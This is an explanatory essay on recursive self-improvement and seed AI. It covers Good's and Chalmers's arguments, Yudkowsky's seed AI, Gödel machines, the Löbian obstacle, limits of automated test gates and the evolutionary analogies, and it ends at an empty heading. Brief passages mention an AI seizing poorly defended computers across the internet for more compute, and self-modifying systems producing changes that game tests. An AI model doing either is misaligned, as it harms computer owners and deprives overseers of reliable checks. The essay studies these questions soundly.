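# Recursive Self-Improvement and Seed AI: Whether It Can Work, and What Brain Evolution Shows About It

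## What recursive self-improvement and seed AI mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps produce a better system, which is then better at producing the next one. A seed AI is a system built for this purpose. It starts below or near human ability and can understand and rewrite its own design. Some researchers expect this process to end in an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in machine intelligence that leaves human ability far behind. Others expect each improvement to make the next one harder to find, so that the process slows down or stops. Part of the disagreement is about whether the evolution of the human brain from much less capable brains resembles a machine improving itself.

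### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected this to lead to an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it.

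Three years later came the version that most writers quote. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
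3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on.
5. There will therefore be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Good's definition of the machine implies that it would be better than people at designing machines, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. Even if a machine can design a better one, each further improvement may be harder than the last, and Good's wording does not account for this.

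In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument as a chain of systems, each of which creates a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. The chain continues only if a more intelligent system is also correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers called this missing assumption the proportionality thesis and thought it the most promising point for an opponent to attack.

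How far self-improvement goes depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting system. Chalmers suggests, for illustration, that a hundred times human intelligence would count as superintelligence. He also describes a case in which the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. Even after endless generations, intelligence in that case never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Every machine in both series designs a better one, so Good's premises don't determine which series would occur.

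The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Good considered such a limit in 1962 and thought it unlikely. The argument can also depend on how intelligence is measured, since an argument that works on one scale can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers replied that the thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over the limited range that leads to superintelligence. The argument also does not need a general measure of intelligence if some narrower ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and other abilities improve with it.

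An ordinary program that improves its own code can quickly run out of improvements to make. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) considers a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster and is then run on its own code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, with no further gain after a few more passes. The program gets faster at the one kind of rewriting it can do, but it doesn't gain the ability to do other kinds.

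### Four claims that the term runs together

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for several different claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define these claims separately in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

A system has a **feedback loop** when its outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have one. Machine tools, for example, make the parts of better machine tools. In AI, developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, as Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

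**Full automation of AI research** means that AI does the work instead of people. Cunningham and his co-authors define a closely related condition, automatability, as AI being able to make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. Automation may come later than automatability, because slow adoption or regulation can keep people in the jobs. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for something close to full automation. Its *When AI builds itself* uses the term to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

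**Self-sustaining acceleration** is progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power ("compute"), stay fixed. A capability that doubles every year does not qualify, because its growth rate is constant. Nor does progress that speeds up only because a company buys more chips. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if good ideas become scarce faster than the automated researchers improve, or if experiments have to wait for a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues criticise Good's argument on this ground.

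In some growth models, an **intelligence explosion** occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. By contrast, a quantity that doubles every week is still finite on any given date. Chalmers uses an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how growth could become infinite by a finite date. Suppose that AI systems design computers, and that each doubling of computer speed takes two years of work as the systems experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years. Physical limits rule out a literal infinity, so many writers, including Chalmers in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), use the term more loosely to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent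 one.

Under the opening definition, a feedback loop counts as recursive self-improvement only if the new system is better at producing its successor. People may still do part of the work. The definition leaves open whether the improvement accelerates and, if so, for how long.

Economists put that question in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. The output of most interest is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a one per cent increase in total research effort.

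### What a system could change

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, weights or training, whether or not it makes later changes easier. The change need not be an improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection. Some of what researchers call self-improvement does not change the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) includes *Self-Refine* among the uses of the word, although that method has a language model revise its own answer without changing the model itself.

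Lasting changes can affect six things:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. With a method called SEAL, which *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes, a model generates the material that updates its own weights.
- The scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. A system called STOP rewrites its scaffold and leaves the language model as it was, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026).
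- The training method. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible.
- The architecture, or the plan by which a model's parts connect. An AI system might devise a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture of today's leading language models.
- The chips. An AI system might design a faster processor and then run on it.
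- The organisation that builds the system. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code and looks for defects before they take effect.

Whether any of these changes is recursive depends on how it affects the improver, the term *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications. Under the practical test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, a change is recursive if the system keeps it and it alters how the system produces the next improvement.

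STOP's rewriting of its scaffold passes this test because the code it edits is the code that does the improving. A change to how an AI company is organised also passes, at least when it affects research or review, because the company is itself an improver made up of staff, AI agents, tests and computers. New weights, a new training method or a new architecture change the improver only if the resulting model takes part in the next round of work. If Claude speeds up the training of a small model that nobody will use for research, Claude is no better at the task afterwards. Faster chips let an improver do more in a day without changing its methods. Yampolskiy argues that a system gets no better at improving itself by acquiring more memory of a kind it already has, but that engineering a faster kind of memory could count as such an improvement.

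An improver can also stay fixed while the things it works on get better. In neural architecture search, a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best, but its search procedure doesn't change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) classes this as weak self-improvement, which it argues inevitably leads to diminishing returns, and reserves the strong form for systems that improve their capacity to improve. Higher scores alone don't show which form a system has. To test whether a revised improver is better than the old one, Liu and colleagues recommend giving both the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what each achieves.

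*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a model with frozen weights can keep becoming more capable by rewriting its scaffold, sometimes in jumps, but that the weights plausibly limit what any scaffold can achieve. If so, unlimited improvement would also require changing the weights or the architecture.

Writers on the subject also disagree about what the "self" is, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, puts the question to the AI companies. If a program replaces most of its own code several times, it is not obvious that it is still the same program. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding this problem by calling the process recursive source-code improvement. He also doubts that it counts as self-improvement when human scientists use better software tools to build better AI, since the scientists themselves are not enhanced. *How Could AI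 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computers together, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The broader definition fits current practice better but makes it harder to tell how much of an improvement is due to the AI.

The question became practical in 2026 because AI companies began to hand much of this work to their own models. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. Fortune reported that by September it was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development under human supervision. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

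### Natural selection, brains and learning

Natural selection is the process by which heritable differences that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common in a population. Some of these differences come from mutations, which are random changes in the DNA that parents pass on. Nobody plans mutations, and they do not arise because they would be useful. Over many generations, small differences can add up to an organ as intricate as an eye. Lineages also differ in evolvability, their capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Each individual grows a new brain under the influence of its genome (its complete set of DNA) and its surroundings. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to list the brain's many trillions of connections one by one. Learning within a lifetime, such as picking up a language, alters those connections, but the changes die with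 the brain because genes do not carry them to the next generation. Humans pass on knowledge through cumulative culture, in which people teach and imitate one another and each generation builds on the last.

### The main positions

Advocates of seed AI hold that a program able to understand and rewrite its own design could compound its gains, because each rewrite would also make it better at rewriting itself. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) draws on the history of the human lineage to argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate design may find large gains within reach. Critics of this analogy answer that brain evolution is a different kind of process, since no brain in that history redesigned itself or the selection that acted on it. Sceptics who stress diminishing returns accept that AI can improve AI, but doubt that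 the gains will keep pace with the growing difficulty of each step. Others expect more gradual improvement through research as a whole, with people and AI systems making better code, chips and training methods over years, and no single program getting far ahead of the rest.

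## The case for seed AI: a program that understands and rewrites itself

Yudkowsky developed the idea of seed AI in writings from about 1999 to 2008. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list reply from November 1999, he said he had first published the term more than eight months earlier. In a 2000 notice, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he specified that a seed AI rewrites its source code, the program text that programmers write. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) relied on such a system to enhance itself until it could decide what to do next.

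The fullest account is Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a book chapter printed in 2007. He described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He argued that programmers would first have to build a complete mind out of crude parts, and only then could its intelligence, however weak, help improve those parts. At first it could work only on small pieces of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied.

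### Advantages of a mind made of code

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips in 2002 could carry out billions of sequential steps in the same time. An AI would have to use some of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel processing. Even so, Yudkowsky expected simple, routine thinking to run orders of magnitude faster than in people.

A program also doesn't get bored or distracted. One example is the optimising compiler, which translates a programmer's code into fast machine code. A skilled person can still do better on a short stretch of code, but the compiler is equally thorough on every line, so programmers now leave most of the job to it. Yudkowsky thought a more advanced AI could be as thorough with the higher levels of its own design.

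People have almost no access to the workings of their own minds. They can remember a birthday party, but they cannot observe the brain storing the memory, and they cannot rewire their neurons at will. A mind made of code could in principle inspect and change its own workings. It could also add new hardware to itself and share memories and skills directly with other AIs.

Yudkowsky also wanted to give the AI a sense for code. People see edges and shapes without effort but have to reason their way through a program, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, modeled this sense on the brain's visual cortex. It would pick out low-level features of code, then mid-level and high-level ones, and leave goals and design to the rest of the mind. An AI with such a sense might program better than people before it matched them in general intelligence.

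The 2002 chapter also describes human strengths that offset these advantages. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), and Yudkowsky judged its raw computing power to be far beyond that of any supercomputer then in use. He also warned that a real AI would not automatically inherit the strengths of ordinary programs. Language models support this warning in one respect, because engineers can inspect every bit of the hardware they run on, yet a model cannot read off how its own weights produce an answer.

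### A mind that works on its own design

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about these ideas in 2008. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, very fast rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky's posts divide the work behind any solved problem into five levels:

- The object level is a specific problem, such as building a bridge.
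- The knowledge level includes facts such as how gravity works.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method.
- The cognitive level consists of the brain's own algorithms, which do most of the work and which people cannot observe.
- The metacognitive level is the process that built those algorithms. In humans this was natural selection. In an AI it is the programmers, at least to begin with.

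An advanced AI asked to write a chess program uses its knowledge and algorithms without changing them. It can treat a request for a better way to store and retrieve memories as another programming problem. But if its own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and think better afterwards. This means the AI can work on the structure of its own thinking. Yudkowsky argued that the invention of farming or science was different because it left the human brain's circuitry unchanged.

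The 2002 chapter also distinguishes weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays fixed, from strong self-improvement. One of its examples of the weak kind is human culture, which builds on itself while human brains stay roughly the same.

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of feedback with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, total income grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). Over fifty years, a $100 bond paying 10 per cent earns $500 in the first case and more than $11,600 in the second. He did not think an equation like this could describe a real self-improving AI.

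Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would almost always either stall or run away. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to the release of k more. If k is 1.0006, the reaction is about 400 times as strong after 10,000 rounds, and if k is 0.9994, it shrinks to about 1/400 of its original strength. In the comparison, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. To grow at a moderate pace, a system would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. He had been more cautious in 2002, when he wrote that nobody could infer from the growth of human culture how fast a seed AI would improve, either early on or later.

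The earlier chapter also describes stages through which a seed AI might pass, on scales that need not advance together:

| Stage | What the AI understands of its code | How its improvements arise | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can speed up code without changing the algorithm | Fixed routines find them and soon run out | Programmers, with an AI no more useful than a compiler |
| 2 | It can change algorithms to fit simple ideas of what the code is for | A search finds a few more, at exponentially rising cost | Programmers, while the AI improves a handful of parts |
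| 3 | It can link measures of usefulness to algorithms, and so invent and test new ones | Many are in view at any time, but only programmers open up new kinds | The AI does a significant share, and programmers supply the creativity |
| 4 | It understands how its parts together produce intelligence | Some make the AI smarter and bring new ones into view | Both make the same kinds of improvement, and programmers are better at it or have more time |

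Yudkowsky's example of stage 2 understanding was an AI that could see what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common. No AI could do this by itself in 2002, but language models now do it routinely. Claude's share of the code at Anthropic suggests that the division of work there has reached about stage 3. Yudkowsky also named later stages that he left off his list, in which the AI contributes as much as its programmers, then more, and finally keeps improving without them.

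### Five assumptions

The argument for a fast rise depends on five assumptions:

1. The system can read its own design.
2. It can find better designs by thinking, without trying out enormous numbers of variants.
3. It can check a change before adopting it.
4. Large gains need little new hardware.
5. Its skill at design grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

A slower kind of recursive self-improvement could do without some of these. For example, a research organisation with enough time and computing power for experiments can improve AI systems that nobody fully understands.

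### Reading the design when it consists of weights

The main objection to seed AI in its original form is that no line of code in a modern language model states how it plans or remembers. Yudkowsky had in mind programs whose developers write out the design, but the developers of a language model write only the program that trains it. Training then sets billions of weights, which form a vast table of numbers with few clear boundaries between one function and another. A model that examined its own weights could not improve its memory by looking up the memory module and rewriting it.

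Defenders of seed AI reply that an AI can improve itself without understanding its weights. They compare the weights to compiled code, the machine-readable output that programmers rarely edit by hand. In this comparison, the source code is the network's architecture, training procedure, choice of data and settings. An AI can rewrite all of that source code and train a successor. Human researchers already improve models this way, so the opacity of the weights does not prevent self-improvement.

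A system that improves itself by editing its training code loses much of the speed expected of seed AI. An edit to ordinary code takes effect as soon as the program runs again, but an edit to training code requires a new training run, which for a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The system also can't tell from the new code what abilities or goals the trained weights will have, so if it has goals of its own, it might have reason not to train a successor at all.

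A future AI might learn to edit weights directly, much as AI systems learned to predict how proteins fold. Doubters answer that working out how to change each weight probably takes about as much computation as the training it would replace.

The researcher Max Daniel questions the intuition that code is easier to improve than a brain. Physically, rearranging matter on a hard disk is not obviously easier than rearranging it in a skull. Editing code seems easy because people have built layers of abstraction, from machine instructions up to programming languages, that make a program's workings readable to humans. Daniel suspects this was possible only because today's programs are much simpler than human thought. If so, an AI as complex as a person might find its own code as hard to edit as people find their brains.

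There are good replies to part of this objection. Developers can copy an AI and test many changes in parallel, and training a new version takes less time than raising a child. Daniel agreed that copying would help, but thought it might suggest a sudden growth in the number of AI systems more than recursive self-improvement. Some abilities may also depend on slow feedback from the physical world, however fast the training is.

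### Finding better designs: the case of Eurisko

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could find improvements by thinking. If people can build an AI of human-level intelligence, he reasoned, it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that it could never learn to improve the code they wrote. This is a good argument that self-improvement is possible, but we can infer little from it about the pace. One human-level AI adds one programmer to the team that built it, unless it works faster than a person or is copied.

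In the 1980s, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, an early attempt at a program that improves its own methods. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some heuristics proposed new ones and could operate on any rule in the system, including themselves. From the rule about extreme cases, for example, Eurisko derived "investigate cases close to extremes". In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky says that most of the conceptual effort went into a language for writing heuristics that could change one another without constantly breaking.

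Lenat applied Eurisko with some success to the design of computer chips and to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human before. Its self-improvement then petered out, as each round of changes led to fewer useful ones. Lenat had helped throughout by pruning the heuristics, and eventually he could not get it to improve any further.

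Yudkowsky's explanation is that Eurisko lacked insight, by which he means abstract knowledge of where good solutions are likely to be. It changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, so it searched the space of possible designs too slowly. In Lenat's account too, Eurisko could modify itself but knew too little to choose its modifications well. He gave this as his reason for moving on to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

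Eurisko is weak evidence about self-improvement in general. Lenat did not release the source code, other researchers disputed the results, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that reports of them "may have been mildly exaggerated". Hardly anyone reused the design, not even Lenat. Language models also start with much of the knowledge Eurisko lacked, since their training data includes much of what people have written about programming and AI research.

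### Proving that a change helps: the Gödel machine

A self-improving program needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones before it adopts them. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest possible method, which is to require a mathematical proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

1. **The initial program** has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world. A proof searcher looks for ways to improve the whole program. The program also contains axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe its hardware, its own code, the cost of each operation and what its designers know about the environment.
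2. **The utility function** defines what counts as better. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Time spent on computing counts as a cost, because it uses up some of that life.
3. **The proof searcher** runs many small programs that generate proofs. Fixed instructions control what may enter a proof, so no invalid step can get in. The searcher is looking for one kind of theorem: that switching to a particular new program now gives higher utility than keeping the present code and continuing the search.
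4. **The rewrite rule** applies once the searcher has found such a proof. The machine checks that there is still time to make the switch at the moment that the proof specifies. It then hands control to the new program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds for any utility function that designers can write down formally, provided that the axioms are consistent. It states that when the machine proves it should switch to a new program, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This is because keeping the present code includes the option of adopting anything the searcher might find later. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, the machine could not prove that switching now is the better choice. The proof also has to account for every later self-modification that the switch makes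 possible, so the machine cannot adopt a change that brings an early gain but ruins what follows.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine may have to ignore some real improvements even with unlimited computing power. The search can also be slow, because the searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to probabilities set at the start. If the program that would find the proof has a probability of one in a million, the search can take about a million times as long as running that program alone. This factor is a constant, so it drops out of the standard mathematical measure of efficiency, but it would still delay a real machine.

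The theorem also does not guarantee that the result is the best program possible. It compares a rewrite only with what the machine would otherwise have done. It also takes the axioms and the utility function as given, so a consistent but false description of the environment could lead to a rewrite that is provably good but bad in practice. The machine does protect its utility function, because it can replace that function only if the replacement is useful according to the current one.

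Some proofs would be easy. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine it uses constantly, a Gödel machine only has to show that the change would save more time than it takes to make. Schmidhuber argues that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is doubtful, because engineers constantly adopt changes that tests support but nobody can prove to be improvements. Almost all progress in neural networks has come this way. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

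### The Löbian obstacle

Proof faces a further difficulty when the new program will itself rely on proofs. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that an action is safe, and it is considering a more intelligent successor that will follow the same rule. The machine cannot list and check the successor's future actions, because the purpose of the successor is to think of things the machine cannot. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

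The machine therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out, because it states that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. If the machine could prove the guarantee for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the harmful ones. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine cannot even certify the reasoning it used before the change.

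The machine could still justify trusting a successor that reasons in a weaker system than T, but that successor would need a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Trusting successors without any reason causes a different failure, which *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. An agent leaves a task to its future self, which does the same, and the task never gets done.

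Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle:

- The machine can restrict what the successor may do. In *Paradoxes of rational agency*, the second agent may think but not act, which turns the problem into one that the logic can handle. For a self-modifying program, this could mean putting some parts of the source code off limits.
- The machine can use different rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and it offers two replacements that avoid the problem.
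- The machine can settle for less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* asks only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It also mentions an earlier method that assigns probabilities to statements about the system's own reasoning, and considers this a partial solution.

None of these gives the full guarantee a seed AI would need before it could rewrite anything with complete confidence. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

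The obstacle limits what a system can be certain of, but a system can improve without certainty. Certainty matters most to people who want an AI to keep its goals through a very large number of changes. If each of a million changes carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error is 63 per cent.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

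Most self-improving systems today test their changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps or discards changes to its code according to benchmark scores (*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026). Tests have limits of their own. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change, for all possible programs, if it must decide on each change in a finite time.

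Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A randomized gate that may be wrong up to a third of the time faces the same problem. Picking one good change from a list is no easier, because whatever generates the list can include a program of this kind.

A gate can still reject every bad change if it also rejects some good ones, as the Gödel machine does. It can reject every bad change and accept every good one if it considers a limited number of candidates, runs each for a limited time and defines improvement by the score in that limited test. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which the test score rises at every step while true performance falls. These cases are artificial and don't show how often ordinary changes go wrong. They matter most for systems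 that can anticipate how a test works, because those systems can produce changes that pass the test without being improvements.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, offer a compromise between proof and plain testing. Their system accepts a change only when statistical evidence shows an improvement on a stated objective, and it spreads a fixed allowance of risk over the whole series of changes. Designers must trade off mistaken changes, missed improvements and the effort of checking. This evidence covers only the stated objective, so it cannot show whether that objective is a poor measure.

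### Hardware and growing difficulty

Yudkowsky made bold claims about hardware with little evidence. In 2008 he suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996, but he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate" without real numbers. His fast scenario also allows the AI to acquire more hardware. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, so it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gains orders of magnitude more computing power.

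Modern AI gives some evidence that better software can substitute for hardware. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, and this fall came from better algorithms. But researchers found those algorithms with the help of many experiments, and the compute available for experiments was growing throughout. The estimate does not show how much progress they would have made with a fixed supply of chips.

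The last assumption is that the AI's design skill grows faster than the difficulty of each further improvement. Yudkowsky's example of a failure is an optimising compiler that runs on its own code and soon has no further speed-ups to make. Yampolskiy describes a self-rewriting program that reaches the same limit. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to keep improving, because some of its improvements would reveal new kinds of improvement.

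A slightly more general version of the bond equation allows moderate growth, between stalling and running away, over a wide range of values of its exponent. Let y be a system's ability, and suppose it improves at the rate dy/dt = y^a, where a measures how strongly ability helps with the next step. If a is 1, growth is exponential, and if a is greater than 1, y reaches infinity in finite time. If a is between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. For instance, when a is one half, ability grows roughly with the square of time.

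Yudkowsky expects a high value mainly because of how he interprets the evolution of human intelligence. Hanson replied that earlier innovations had also opened up new ways to grow, so self-improving AI might not be different in kind.

### What proponents hold in 2025 and 2026

The versions of seed AI that researchers defended in 2025 and 2026 require less of the system than the original did. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* still treats self-understanding as the condition for recursive self-improvement. But the system only needs an accurate model of how it will behave, which the paper calls introspection, and doesn't have to read its own source code. If that model is too coarse to predict what a change will do, attempts at improvement level off. The paper accepts that no system can fully certify its own future reasoning or always calculate the value of a change in advance, but concludes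 that this limits recursive self-improvement without ruling it out.

Working systems also rewrite less of themselves than a seed AI would. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) observes that current methods, such as software that automatically searches for better model designs and settings, change some parts of a system and leave the framework around them fixed. AI companies have moved their goal from a program that rewrites itself to a model that can do the research needed to train the next one. Jack Clark's forecast for 2028, for example, describes a model that fully trains its successor. Such a model would need enough compute for every new training run, but it would not need to understand its own weights.

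## The argument that evolution shows large gains are within reach

Writers draw three arguments about AI from the evolution of the human brain. The first, the existence proof, is that people can build AI of human ability because natural selection produced human intelligence without planning it. The second, the argument from returns, is that minds did not become much harder to improve as apes evolved into humans. The third, the sharp left turn, is that machine ability could rise as abruptly as human ability did. The arguments depend on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

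### The existence proof

Chalmers states the existence proof in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. People will therefore produce AI before long, unless something prevents them.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A disaster, a ban or lack of interest could prevent such a system from being developed.

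The argument for the conditional premise is that natural selection produced intelligence without foresight and without any intelligence to start from, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people built aircraft. The same reasoning answers the worry that nobody can build what they do not understand. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that natural selection understood nothing about intelligence. AI developers have also made a lot of progress without understanding it.

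Critics can reply that evolution had help that engineers will lack, such as divine intervention or enormous luck. Chalmers therefore adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. With this wording, anyone who believes in such help must deny that evolution produced intelligence in this way, and the conditional premise becomes easier to accept.

That premise still needs support from outside biology. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two ways to defend it. One is to argue that if a blind search found intelligence without extreme difficulty, engineers should not find the problem extremely difficult either. This depends on optimism about engineers, which evidence from evolution cannot justify, and someone with enough of that optimism would not need the evolutionary argument.

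The other defence is that people could rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate, erring on the high side, that about 10^25 animal neurons exist at any one time. To simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron requires. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16, and another century of growth in computing power at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. Engineers could skip much of the work, for instance by selecting directly for intelligence instead of for survival. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers notes that artificial evolution could take a quite different route, since it only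 has to produce an intelligent system.

### Returns on better brains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes a stronger claim, about how hard each further improvement is. His evidence comes from hominids, a word he uses for the human line since it split from that of chimpanzees. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection kept making hominid brains more capable, and the later gains did not take vastly more time or selection than the earlier ones.
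2. It worked in the same way throughout, so the later gains did not come from a better method of search.
3. Minds therefore did not become much harder to improve between ape and human.
4. Engineers, and AI systems that do engineering, should find these improvements no harder than natural selection did.
5. An AI that works on its own design should therefore make large gains, and each gain will make it better at the work.

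Brain size is part of the evidence. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could have gone to the immune system instead. In a species near evolutionary balance, an extra unit of energy should do about as much for reproduction in one organ as in another. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy. If more thinking brought little benefit, or if more neurons added little to thinking, brains would then shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Because hominid brains grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that better brain design made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

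Yudkowsky warns in a summary of the paper that the fourfold growth in brain size does not show how intelligence scales with it. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. The growth still counts against the view that each step in ability requires exponentially more hardware, since humans did not need brains a hundred times larger than those of their ape-like ancestors.

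The remaining evidence concerns timing. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the later interval should have been far longer than the earlier one. He admits that the three named fossils do not represent equal amounts of improvement, but says the record of tools, campfires and throat anatomy looks roughly steady or slightly accelerating. He also argues that steeply diminishing returns would have given other species time to catch up, for example by developing a simple protolanguage while hominids were still evolving full grammar, but none did.

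### Costs and selection pressure

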